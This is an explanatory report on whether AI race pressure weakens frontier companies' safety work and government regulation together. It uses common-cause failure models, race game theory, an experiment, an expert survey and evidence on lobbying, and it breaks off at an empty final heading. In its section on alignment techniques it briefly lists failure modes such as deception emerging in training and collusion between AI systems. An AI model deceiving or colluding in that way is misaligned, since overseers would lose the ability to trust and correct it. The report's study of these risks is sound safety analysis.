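# Does the AI race weaken company safeguards and regulation at the same time?

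## Layered safeguards and failures that share a cause

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether and how to release them. Governments have begun to add laws and oversight. Neither safeguard is reliable alone, so the public's safety depends partly on one catching what the other misses.

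That hope assumes that company safeguards and regulation rarely fail together, but race pressure could weaken both. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster and accept more risk because a rival company or country may get ahead. A company may cut its testing short because a competitor is about to release a better model, and a government may drop a rule because a rival country has no such rule. Since the 1970s, reliability engineers have studied failures that share a cause, mostly in nuclear power plants. Their concepts apply fairly well to AI, but their numbers don't.

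### Why engineers stack imperfect safeguards

Defense in depth is the engineering term for using several protections against the same harm. A nuclear plant needs to run reliably, but it also has monitoring to catch abnormal operation and emergency plans in case the monitoring is not enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all ten to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with only one of them.

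AI developers already layer safeguards within single products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs and an additional content monitor. The two layers considered here, company safeguards and regulation, are broader.

One layer is company safety work, which covers testing, release decisions and the safety framework. The framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described OpenAI's framework as calling for safeguards and security controls at a "High" rating, and for a halt to further development at a "Critical" rating until those controls met a specified standard. Such frameworks began as voluntary promises,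 and outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep them.

Regulation is the other layer. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models. South Korea has a law on "high-impact" systems in critical sectors, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents.

Even without a race, these layers depend on each other. A transparency law like SB 53 relies on a framework that the company itself wrote, so if the framework is weak, the law mostly makes a weak promise public. Regulators also depend on developers for much of what they know about a model. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand calls this kind of link an intrinsic dependency, in which the state of one component affects how another functions. Race pressure would create what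 he calls an extrinsic dependency, in which the link comes from outside the design, for instance from a stress in the environment.

### Root causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more safeguards fail because of one shared cause. Engineers distinguish the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. Rausand notes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, maintenance staff or location. One of his examples is a group of gas detectors in a single production room. The root cause of their failure is rising humidity, and the coupling factor is the shared room, which exposes them all to it. The detectors may fail on different days, with long gaps between failures.

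For AI, the suspected root cause is race pressure, and the coupling factor would be whatever exposes companies and governments to it at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, and countries may face a similar trade-off if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures. A government that treats its AI companies as strategic assets has a stake in both the competition between companies and the competition between countries.

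Shared causes can be hard to recognize, because they may do different damage in different places. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) discusses a motor-operated valve that fails because somebody set its limit switch wrongly. The NRC does not accept that the failure is a one-off just because the switch on a second valve is set correctly. The underlying fault was poor control of procedures, which could just as well have left the second valve with badly installed packing.

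A canceled safety test and a repealed reporting rule can have the same cause even though they look nothing alike. But if failures don't need to look alike to share a cause, almost any two could be said to share one, so anyone who claims a common cause needs some independent evidence of the link.

### The beta-factor model

The most common way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose each layer fails with probability Q. The model splits Q into a shared part, βQ, which takes out every layer at once, and an independent part, (1 − β)Q, which takes out one layer alone. For two layers:

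chance that both fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two layers each have a 0.1 chance of failing and beta is 0.1, the shared part of that chance is 0.01 and the independent part is 0.09 for each layer. The chance that both fail is then 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.018, compared with 0.01 if the layers were independent. A shared cause behind only one in ten of each layer's failures therefore nearly doubles the risk. More layers of the same sort would help little, because the shared part would stay at 0.01. A third would lower the chance that all fail to about 0.011, compared with 0.001 under full independence.

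Engineers can estimate beta fairly systematically for industrial equipment. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions about topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers yield values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Nobody has a comparable checklist for legislatures and AI companies.

The model also has limits, as Rausand points out. Each failure affects either one item or all of them, and because the total failure rate is held fixed, any effort that lowers beta appears to raise the rate of independent failures. A more basic problem for AI is that race pressure, if it has any effect, makes a company's testing and a government's rules each more likely to fail, rather than disabling both at once.

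### A race example

A second calculation fits that description better. Suppose race pressure is strong half the time and weak half the time. Each layer fails with probability 0.1 when the pressure is weak and 0.5 when it is strong. At any given level of pressure, the two layers fail independently, so the calculation involves no coordination between the company and the government.

| Race pressure | Share of the time | One given layer fails | Both layers fail |
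|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Strong | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Overall | 100% | 30% | 13% |

Each layer fails 30% of the time, and both fail together 13% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail together only 9% of the time (0.3 times 0.3). Five in six of a layer's failures happen when pressure is strong, so one layer's failure is evidence that pressure is strong and that the other layer is more likely to fail too. Once one layer has failed, the other fails 43% of the time (0.13 divided by 0.3).

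These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often race pressure is strong or how much it weakens a safety team or a parliament, and the result depends heavily on the values chosen. If strong pressure raised each layer's chance of failure only to 0.2, both layers would fail 2.5% of the time, barely more than the 2.25% expected if they failed independently. Shared failure is a concern only if race pressure weakens both layers much more than this.

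The example also shows two separate effects of the race. If pressure were always weak, both layers would fail at once 1% of the time. The race adds twelve percentage points to that figure, eight because each layer is worse on average and four because the layers tend to fail together. Evidence that company safety work and regulation have each weakened would therefore not be enough to show that the two are linked.

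The failure of one safeguard could also make the failure of the other less likely. Rausand illustrates this negative dependence with two machines that disturb each other through heat or vibration. When one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to fail. Similarly, a visible failure of company safety work might alarm legislators into acting, and double failures would then occur less than 9% of the time.

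### Alignment techniques and the safety tax

Safeguards that look separate often share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus. They used five coding agents across 23 models and three programming languages to produce 48 versions of one program. The versions still showed substantial common-mode failure, an older term for much the same problem of shared weaknesses.

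Dung and Mai ask how far this is true of alignment techniques, the methods by which developers try to keep AI systems from causing harm. They examine seven. Three train a model on feedback, which comes from human raters, from another AI, or from a supervisor weaker than the model itself. The others are:

- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly
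- iterated amplification, which builds ability up from tasks that a human has broken into pieces
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

They check these techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Six are technical: extreme or sudden jumps in capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, narrow training that worsens behavior broadly, tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform, and alignment training that generalizes in dangerous ways. The seventh is economic, a low willingness or ability to pay a safety tax, which is the money, time or performance given up to make an AI system safer.

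The three feedback methods have a low safety tax, but they share five of the seven failure modes. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those five but have a high safety tax. Debate and representation engineering have a moderate safety tax, and each compensates fairly well for the other's weaknesses. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering could miss, and representation engineering is unaffected by most of the conditions that would make debate fail.

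Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It is rough in places. For example, they suggest in the text that iterated amplification may be open to deception, but their summary table marks it as safe from deception. The pattern in the costs seems more reliable than any single entry in the table.

That pattern sets the safety tax apart among the seven, because the technical failure modes describe how a safeguard might break after a developer adopts it, while a developer unwilling to accept the safety tax never adopts the safeguard. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes its own training method, argues that developers are more likely to use a technique that adds little complexity and reduces capability only slightly. Since the techniques with a low safety tax are the ones that share weaknesses, a company in a hurry will tend to end up with several safeguards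 that fail under the same conditions. Competition could therefore make a company's safeguards less independent even if the company removes none of them.

Dung and Mai leave governance, monitoring and safety evaluations out of scope, but call them promising additions because they differ so much from the training methods. They also look to politics for help with the tax. They argue that private labs will probably not accept a high tax for fear of falling behind, whereas publicly financed projects don't face the same pressures. Whether that is right depends on how governments behave when they too believe they are in a race, which Dung and Mai do not examine.

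Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, comes closer to that question, though long before the present AI industry existed. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, treated the control of a hazard as a single system that runs from legislators down through regulators and company managers to the people doing the work. He argued that the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl did not come from independent errors that happened to coincide. Organizations had drifted toward the accident under pressure to cut costs in a competitive environment. (Chernobyl sits oddly in that list, since a Soviet reactor had no commercial rivals.)

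Rasmussen based his explanation of the drift on defense in depth itself. When several defenses protect against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect, so other people go on relying on it after it is gone. He concluded that layered defenses are likely to decay over time under steady cost pressure.

### Four explanations for two layers weakening together

Suppose company safety work and regulation both weaken over the same two years. At least four explanations would fit, and they make different predictions about what else we would see.

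The shared-cause explanation is that company safeguards and regulation may both be responding to race pressure. If so, we would expect both to loosen when a rival catches up and recover when the pressure eases, in no fixed order. We would also expect the companies under the most competitive pressure to weaken their safeguards the most, and governments that host or hope to host frontier AI companies to loosen regulation more than governments with no stake in the race. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, one anonymous participant rated those who govern AI as highly vulnerable, reasoning that competition directly shapes the policies they pursue. This is one person's opinion, but a clear statement of the mechanism.

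Regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense, would look different. The government need not be under any real race pressure. A public claim that the country must win an AI race is enough, whether or not it is accurate. If capture is at work, rules should loosen after companies lobby, and in the places where they asked for it. Governments that limit the industry's influence should keep their rules even when their country is in the race. Rules that mainly burden smaller competitors might survive or grow. The companies' own safety work need not change, so capture alone explains weaker regulation but not weaker company safeguards.

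In a cascade, one layer's failure causes the other to fail. Engineers usually distinguish this from common-cause failure because the first item to fail shifts its load onto its neighbors, which then fail too, rather than all of them failing from a shared cause. A government might repeal a testing requirement, after which companies stop running tests they had continued only to comply. Or companies might abandon their voluntary frameworks and leave a law that relied on them with little to enforce. The signs of a cascade that starts with the law are a consistent order of failures with a delay between them, company documents that cite the legal change, and no change at companies the law doesn't cover. A cascade is the only case in which preventing the first layer's failure would also prevent the second's.

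The layers may also weaken at the same time by coincidence, a possibility that tends to get too little attention. An election can bring in a party that dislikes regulation in general, in which case rules for banks and power plants should loosen along with rules for AI. A company may change its policy because it has a new chief executive or has lost a lawsuit. If the timing is a coincidence, the failure of one layer doesn't change the probability that the other fails, and the 43% in the race example would fall back to 30%. Coincidence is hard to rule out with a handful of companies, a few governments and a few years of history. Even in industry, common-cause failures are so rare that analysts struggle to get statistically significant results.

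Real cases can mix these explanations. Rasmussen mapped the conflicts behind a number of tanker and ferry accidents and traced several of them to the depressed shipping market of the 1980s. Competition neutralized insurers and national administrations, which looks like a shared cause. During the same slump, the industry also influenced legislators, and shipowners influenced the societies that classify ships, which looks like capture.

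These possibilities lead to four views of the AI case. The most worrying is that the race is real and weakens company safety work and regulation at the same time. A more suspicious view is that companies cite the race to fend off rules they would have opposed anyway. Advocates of light regulation reply that light rules are the right policy in a real race, so loosening rules is not a failure. Others think the race can create demand for rules by alarming the public, officials or the companies themselves.

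## The case that one race weakens both company safety work and regulation

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and so does complying with a law. If the race is a shared cause of weaker testing and weaker regulation, a company worries that testing will delay it while rivals may not wait, and a government worries that its rules will put its own companies behind those abroad. A company might gladly test for another three months if every competitor did too, but refuse to do it alone. A government might feel the same about a licensing rule. The argument doesn't depend on lobbying or bad faith, so it would apply even to well-meaning companies and incorruptible officials.

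The theory that a race weakens companies' safety work goes back to at least 2013 and is fairly well developed. There is less theory about governments, and very little direct evidence that the same pressure affects both.

### The race to the bottom among companies

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield start with why companies in most industries make their products reasonably safe. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set rules. These three incentives work less well for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and often the developer can't either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

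Competition weakens these incentives further. Suppose coming first is worth more than coming second, and a company can spend its safety budget on going faster instead. If one company cuts its safety work, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, so they have a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, each is in about the same position as before, but every system is more dangerous. The companies would have preferred that none of them made cuts, which makes this a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues think the cuts could go on until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

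They also ask why this doesn't happen in every industry. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, they argue, is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

It therefore matters whether the race also affects governments, since regulation helps keep standards from falling too low in other industries. Askell and colleagues discuss this only briefly. They point out that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules might set off regulatory competition, in which governments compete by adjusting their rules to attract or protect firms. In a footnote, they cite research showing that regulatory competition can also raise standards.

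The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which the paper acknowledges may not exist in AI. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and wait until the law is clearer. The paper describes its analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its system works safely with probability s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

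Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and one of them trims its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. The price is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance at

s = μ/(en)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

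More knowledge makes things worse. With two teams and the same starting values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. A law that made companies disclose how capable their unreleased models are might therefore sharpen a race. (Disclosing safety practices is a different matter, which the model doesn't cover.)

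Enmity is probably the part of the model most relevant to governments. The staff of two AI companies in the same city may not much mind which company succeeds, so long as the system is safe, but two hostile states might mind a great deal. In the model, that alone is enough to make both states less careful.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and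 is more likely to end in doom.

They also find a critical market size above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so dropping out gives it little protection and forfeits its chance of winning.

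Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. When the market has few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can invest in both speed and safety. Above the critical size, they make it more dangerous. A government that limited access to computing power could therefore improve safety in a crowded market but reduce it in a concentrated one.

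In this model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. The firms may even want common rules, but it is hard for a firm to make a commitment to slow down believable.

Competition can also make firms more cautious than is good for their profits. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or test it first and release it later. The first to release gains market share, which tempts both to release too early. But a release also shows the rival whether the technology is safe, so each firm has some reason to wait and let the other take the risk. Which incentive is stronger depends largely on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. As that probability rises, the firms go from releasing too early to holding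 back more than would maximize their joint profit, and at high enough risk both test before deciding whether to release.

Early release is also more likely when the two firms' systems resemble each other, because similarity raises the chance that both turn out to be safe, and a head start is worth the most when both are safe. This is concerning because frontier AI companies use broadly similar methods. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so it is of little use for judging the risk of irreversible disasters.

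### A worked game with two governments

These models are mainly about developers. The following game, an illustration invented for this report, adds governments that compete with each other.

Each of N firms chooses a speed x between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the sum of all speeds, and if it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability x. The firm gains 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise, so firm i expects

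xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) / (x₁ + … + x_N)

Losing is as bad as a disaster for the firm, as it is for Armstrong and colleagues' teams when enmity is 1. A firm without rivals would win anyway and would go as slowly as it could. With rivals, each firm speeds up until a little more speed costs as much in added danger as it brings in added chances of winning. If all firms choose the same speed, that happens at

x = (N − 1)/(2N − 1)

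which is 1/3 for two firms and 4/9 for five. It never passes 1/2, however many firms take part. Because the firms all move at the same speed, x is also the overall chance of disaster. Two firms racing at 1/3 each win half the time, exactly as they would if both crawled.

The two firms are now in different countries. Each government can cap its firm's speed at 0.2 and cares only about that firm's payoff. If only one country has a cap, the uncapped firm chooses a speed of about 0.29.

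| Caps in force | Payoff of each firm | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 0.40 and 0.40 | 20% |
| One country | 0.327 (capped) and 0.420 (free) | 25% |
| Neither country | 0.33 and 0.33 | 33% |

A government gains by dropping its cap whether the other country keeps its own (0.420 versus 0.40) or has none (0.33 versus 0.327). Both governments therefore drop their caps, although each would have preferred that both caps stay. Even without lobbying by the firms, the rivalry that made them speed up has also removed the rule that would have slowed them down.

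The gains that drive this result are small, about 0.02 in the first case and less than 0.01 in the second. A modest downside to dropping a cap, such as public anger, would be enough to keep it in place. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about what governments care about.

### Governments that compete through their rules

Real governments can do more than keep or drop a cap. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game with several moves, first within a country and then between countries. Within a country, the government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or look for ways around the rules, and the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Companies that find the rules too costly can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China over censorship.

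Governments compete for AI investment and strategic advantage, and companies play them off against one another. In the journal article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues argue that this forces a choice between two dangers. If rules differ but markets stay open, companies can move to the most lenient country, known as regulatory arbitrage. Governments can prevent this by applying their own rules to everyone who sells in their market, but that breaks up the world market.

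Lancieri and colleagues distinguish four possible outcomes:

- many national regimes that tolerate some evasion
- international harmonization
- one large market whose strict rules companies adopt everywhere
- fragmentation into separate national systems

Only some of these outcomes involve weaker rules. The strict-market outcome, often called the Brussels effect, is nearly the opposite of a race to the bottom. For example, when the European Union required USB-C chargers, Apple changed its phones worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU can repeat this with AI, partly because Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some of their latest AI models in Europe.

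They expect regulation to fragment, with governments insisting on their own rules where the stakes are highest, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperating selectively elsewhere. Their main current example is the US executive order of January 2025 that rescinded several earlier AI safety measures. They read it as a signal to investors that the United States would regulate lightly. That makes stricter rules more expensive for everyone else, so race pressure would spread from one government to the next.

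Lancieri and colleagues also describe the order as a shift toward the commercial interests of American AI companies. That describes regulatory capture, or is at least compatible with it. Their framework allows for both race pressure and capture but gives no way to tell them apart, which makes the order a less clear example of race pressure. China also complicates the shared-cause view because it is certainly in the race, yet Lancieri and colleagues note that it keeps strict controls on training data and foreign AI systems. Race pressure may loosen rules that slow domestic companies while leaving alone, or even tightening, rules that serve state control.

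Choi and colleagues note that several competition authorities have published reports on the market for general-purpose models, but none has systematically examined how competition affects safety. They suggest two possible explanations. The authorities may think safety is outside their job, or they may care more about lowering barriers to entry so that their countries can keep up in the global race. If the second is right, the race has affected what regulators study as well as what they require, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model the extra firms that enter would add to the danger. But this explanation is a guess about the authorities' motives.

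### How people behaved in an experimental race

This reasoning assumes that people take more risks under competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of participants into a simple race. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice added to the player's own risk of a setback, which could happen only to a player who won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

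The groups differed only in the risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In the fullest version of their analysis, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round. Players whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

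The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players more careful, at least after a round in which both had played Safe, but the effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on the results.

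The experiment best supports one step in the race-to-the-bottom argument, that one company's safety cuts lead to another's. It can't show that competition makes people act less safely than they otherwise would, because every participant had a rival. The setbacks also hurt only the players, whereas real companies can pass much of the harm on to the public, which would presumably make Unsafe choices more tempting. The game had no regulator, so it tests company safeguards but not their link to regulation.

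### What experts judge, and what they were not asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert study mentioned earlier, surveyed specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own answers. One of the 24 risks they rated was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

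The panel gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. It estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

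In a second scenario, companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. This might mean that race pressure is fairly easy to manage, but the scenario assumes that companies and governments make the effort. If the shared-cause view is right, they may not do so while racing.

The study comes closest to that view in its discussion, which describes AI developers and governance bodies as "at risk of weakening together rather than compensating for one another". It argues that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to press governments for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation instead. This mechanism differs somewhat from the one in the worked game, because here the race affects regulation through company lobbying.

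The panel never rated the chance that company safety work and regulation would weaken together. That sentence is the research team's interpretation of other answers. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field. People who study a danger may well overestimate it. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the race seriously, but weaker evidence of how much damage it does.

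Bengio, Clare and colleagues are more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They discuss competition under the heading of market failures and qualify nearly every claim with "may" or "can", including the earlier one about firms and countries that put safety first. They list regulatory arbitrage among the problems that are harder to solve without international coordination, but add that coordination has drawbacks too, including slow negotiations and less room for countries to experiment. They don't estimate how much safety work or regulation the race has displaced.

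Bengio and colleagues also report some evidence against this view. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, a year of intense competition, and several jurisdictions began to make voluntary practices legally required. Publishing a framework doesn't make it effective, and Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that such measures work in the long run. Still, if race pressure reliably weakened both company safeguards and regulation, the amount of formal safety policy should probably not have grown.

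*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilizational disaster, sensibly holds that anyone who claims competition has weakened testing or delayed an intervention must show that it did so in the specific case. Competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and customers' demand for reliable systems can all change the outcome.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

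The example game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by dropping its cap whatever the other does, but when both drop their caps, both end up worse off than if they had kept them. People often describe the real race this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the comparison. Suppose two sides can each build a superintelligent AI or hold off. Let W be the value of winning with a safe system, D the cost of doom to everyone, and p the chance that whichever system comes first causes doom. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects

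(1 − p)W − pD

which is positive only if p is below W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10%. Above that, even a completely selfish side would rather hold off, provided the other side does too.

If the other side is going to build anyway, the risk of doom is p whatever the first side does, and joining in at least gives the first side a chance of winning. This logic keeps the firms described by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in a race with negative expected value. Game theorists call such a situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold off and one in which both build.

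The same change alters the outcome of the worked game. Suppose each government also counts a loss of D whenever either firm causes a disaster, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, and the firms behave as before. Dropping a cap then adds to each government's expected loss, because it raises the chance of disaster by five to eight percentage points. Once D is above about 0.38, each government does better by keeping its cap whatever the other does. For any disaster worth worrying about, the harm to a country would surely exceed 38% of what its leading AI company could win.

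Fear of the rival weakens a government's reason to keep the cap. If a safe victory by the other country's firm would be as bad for a government as its own firm's victory would be good, keeping the cap is always the better choice only if D exceeds about 1.8. So a selfish government might rationally keep its safety rules or drop them, depending on how bad it considers a disaster compared with defeat.

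*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest and that governments that favor it misjudge its risks and benefits. Racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. Winning may also bring less benefit than these governments think, since the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. The best reason to race is to stop an adversary from gaining such an advantage, but that is an equally good reason for international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence.

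That conclusion is about what well-informed actors should do. Governments can be badly informed, and officials may care more about the next election than about a disaster that might follow. An official who thinks the chance of doom is 1% and one who thinks it is 20% could be playing different games with the same rival. The objection refutes the claim that competition must strip away regulation, but competition may still often do so when a government discounts the danger or doesn't trust its rival to hold back. In a stag hunt, a government that believes its rival will never stop has a reason to race, even if the belief is false.

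## The case that companies use the race to argue against regulation

If a false belief in a race can be enough to start one, it matters where the belief comes from. Critics of the AI industry blame companies and investors for much of it. They say that, to argue against rules it disliked, the industry promoted the claim that the United States must beat China in AI. On this view, regulation weakened mainly through the industry's influence on government, and it could have weakened even if China had shown little interest in AI.

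Plenty of evidence shows that companies cited the race to argue against regulation, but it is much harder to show that they didn't believe the argument or that it changed what governments did.

### From facial recognition to the AI Action Plan

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, traced the history of the AI race narrative in a 2026 paper with Liu, Hashim and Snell. Liu retold much of that history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It starts in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defense circles took notice.

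In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Few people in Washington expected AGI soon at the time, so companies were using China as an argument against regulation before the current AI race.

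A larger campaign in 2024 opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill targeted the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, so the China argument may not have been what persuaded him.

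In its 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked the race with China in every policy proposal, including faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Most of these proposals have little to do with safety rules. Companies that want public money or contracts also have a reason to promote the race narrative. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

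Transformer, a publication about AI policy, discloses some relevant ties. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist, and has close links with Anthropic. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits Transformer. These ties might bias the article toward regulation, but its criticism extends to two research organizations that the foundation funded. It lists RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among those that apparently shaped the Biden administration's strategy of beating China to AGI.

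### What would count as regulatory capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest because of industry influence on policymakers. By this standard, a bad rule that no company wanted is not capture, and neither is lobbying that fails or leads to a good rule.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. They most often chose these:

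| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting research that suits the industry | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Using technical expertise or social standing to win deference | 7 |
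| Media capture | Influencing officials through the media | 7 |

Wei and colleagues classify the race narrative as agenda-setting. They say companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI in order to win an "AI arms race" with China. Their evidence is one interview with grantmakers at a foundation and one press article. The count of 15 covers all agenda-setting, including companies' efforts to make their own voluntary policies the starting point for law, so it doesn't measure how often companies used the China argument.

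Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or would never come. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 peaked and a year before federal policy changed direction, so the study is better evidence of how capture might happen than of whether it has happened.

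### Lobbyists and election money

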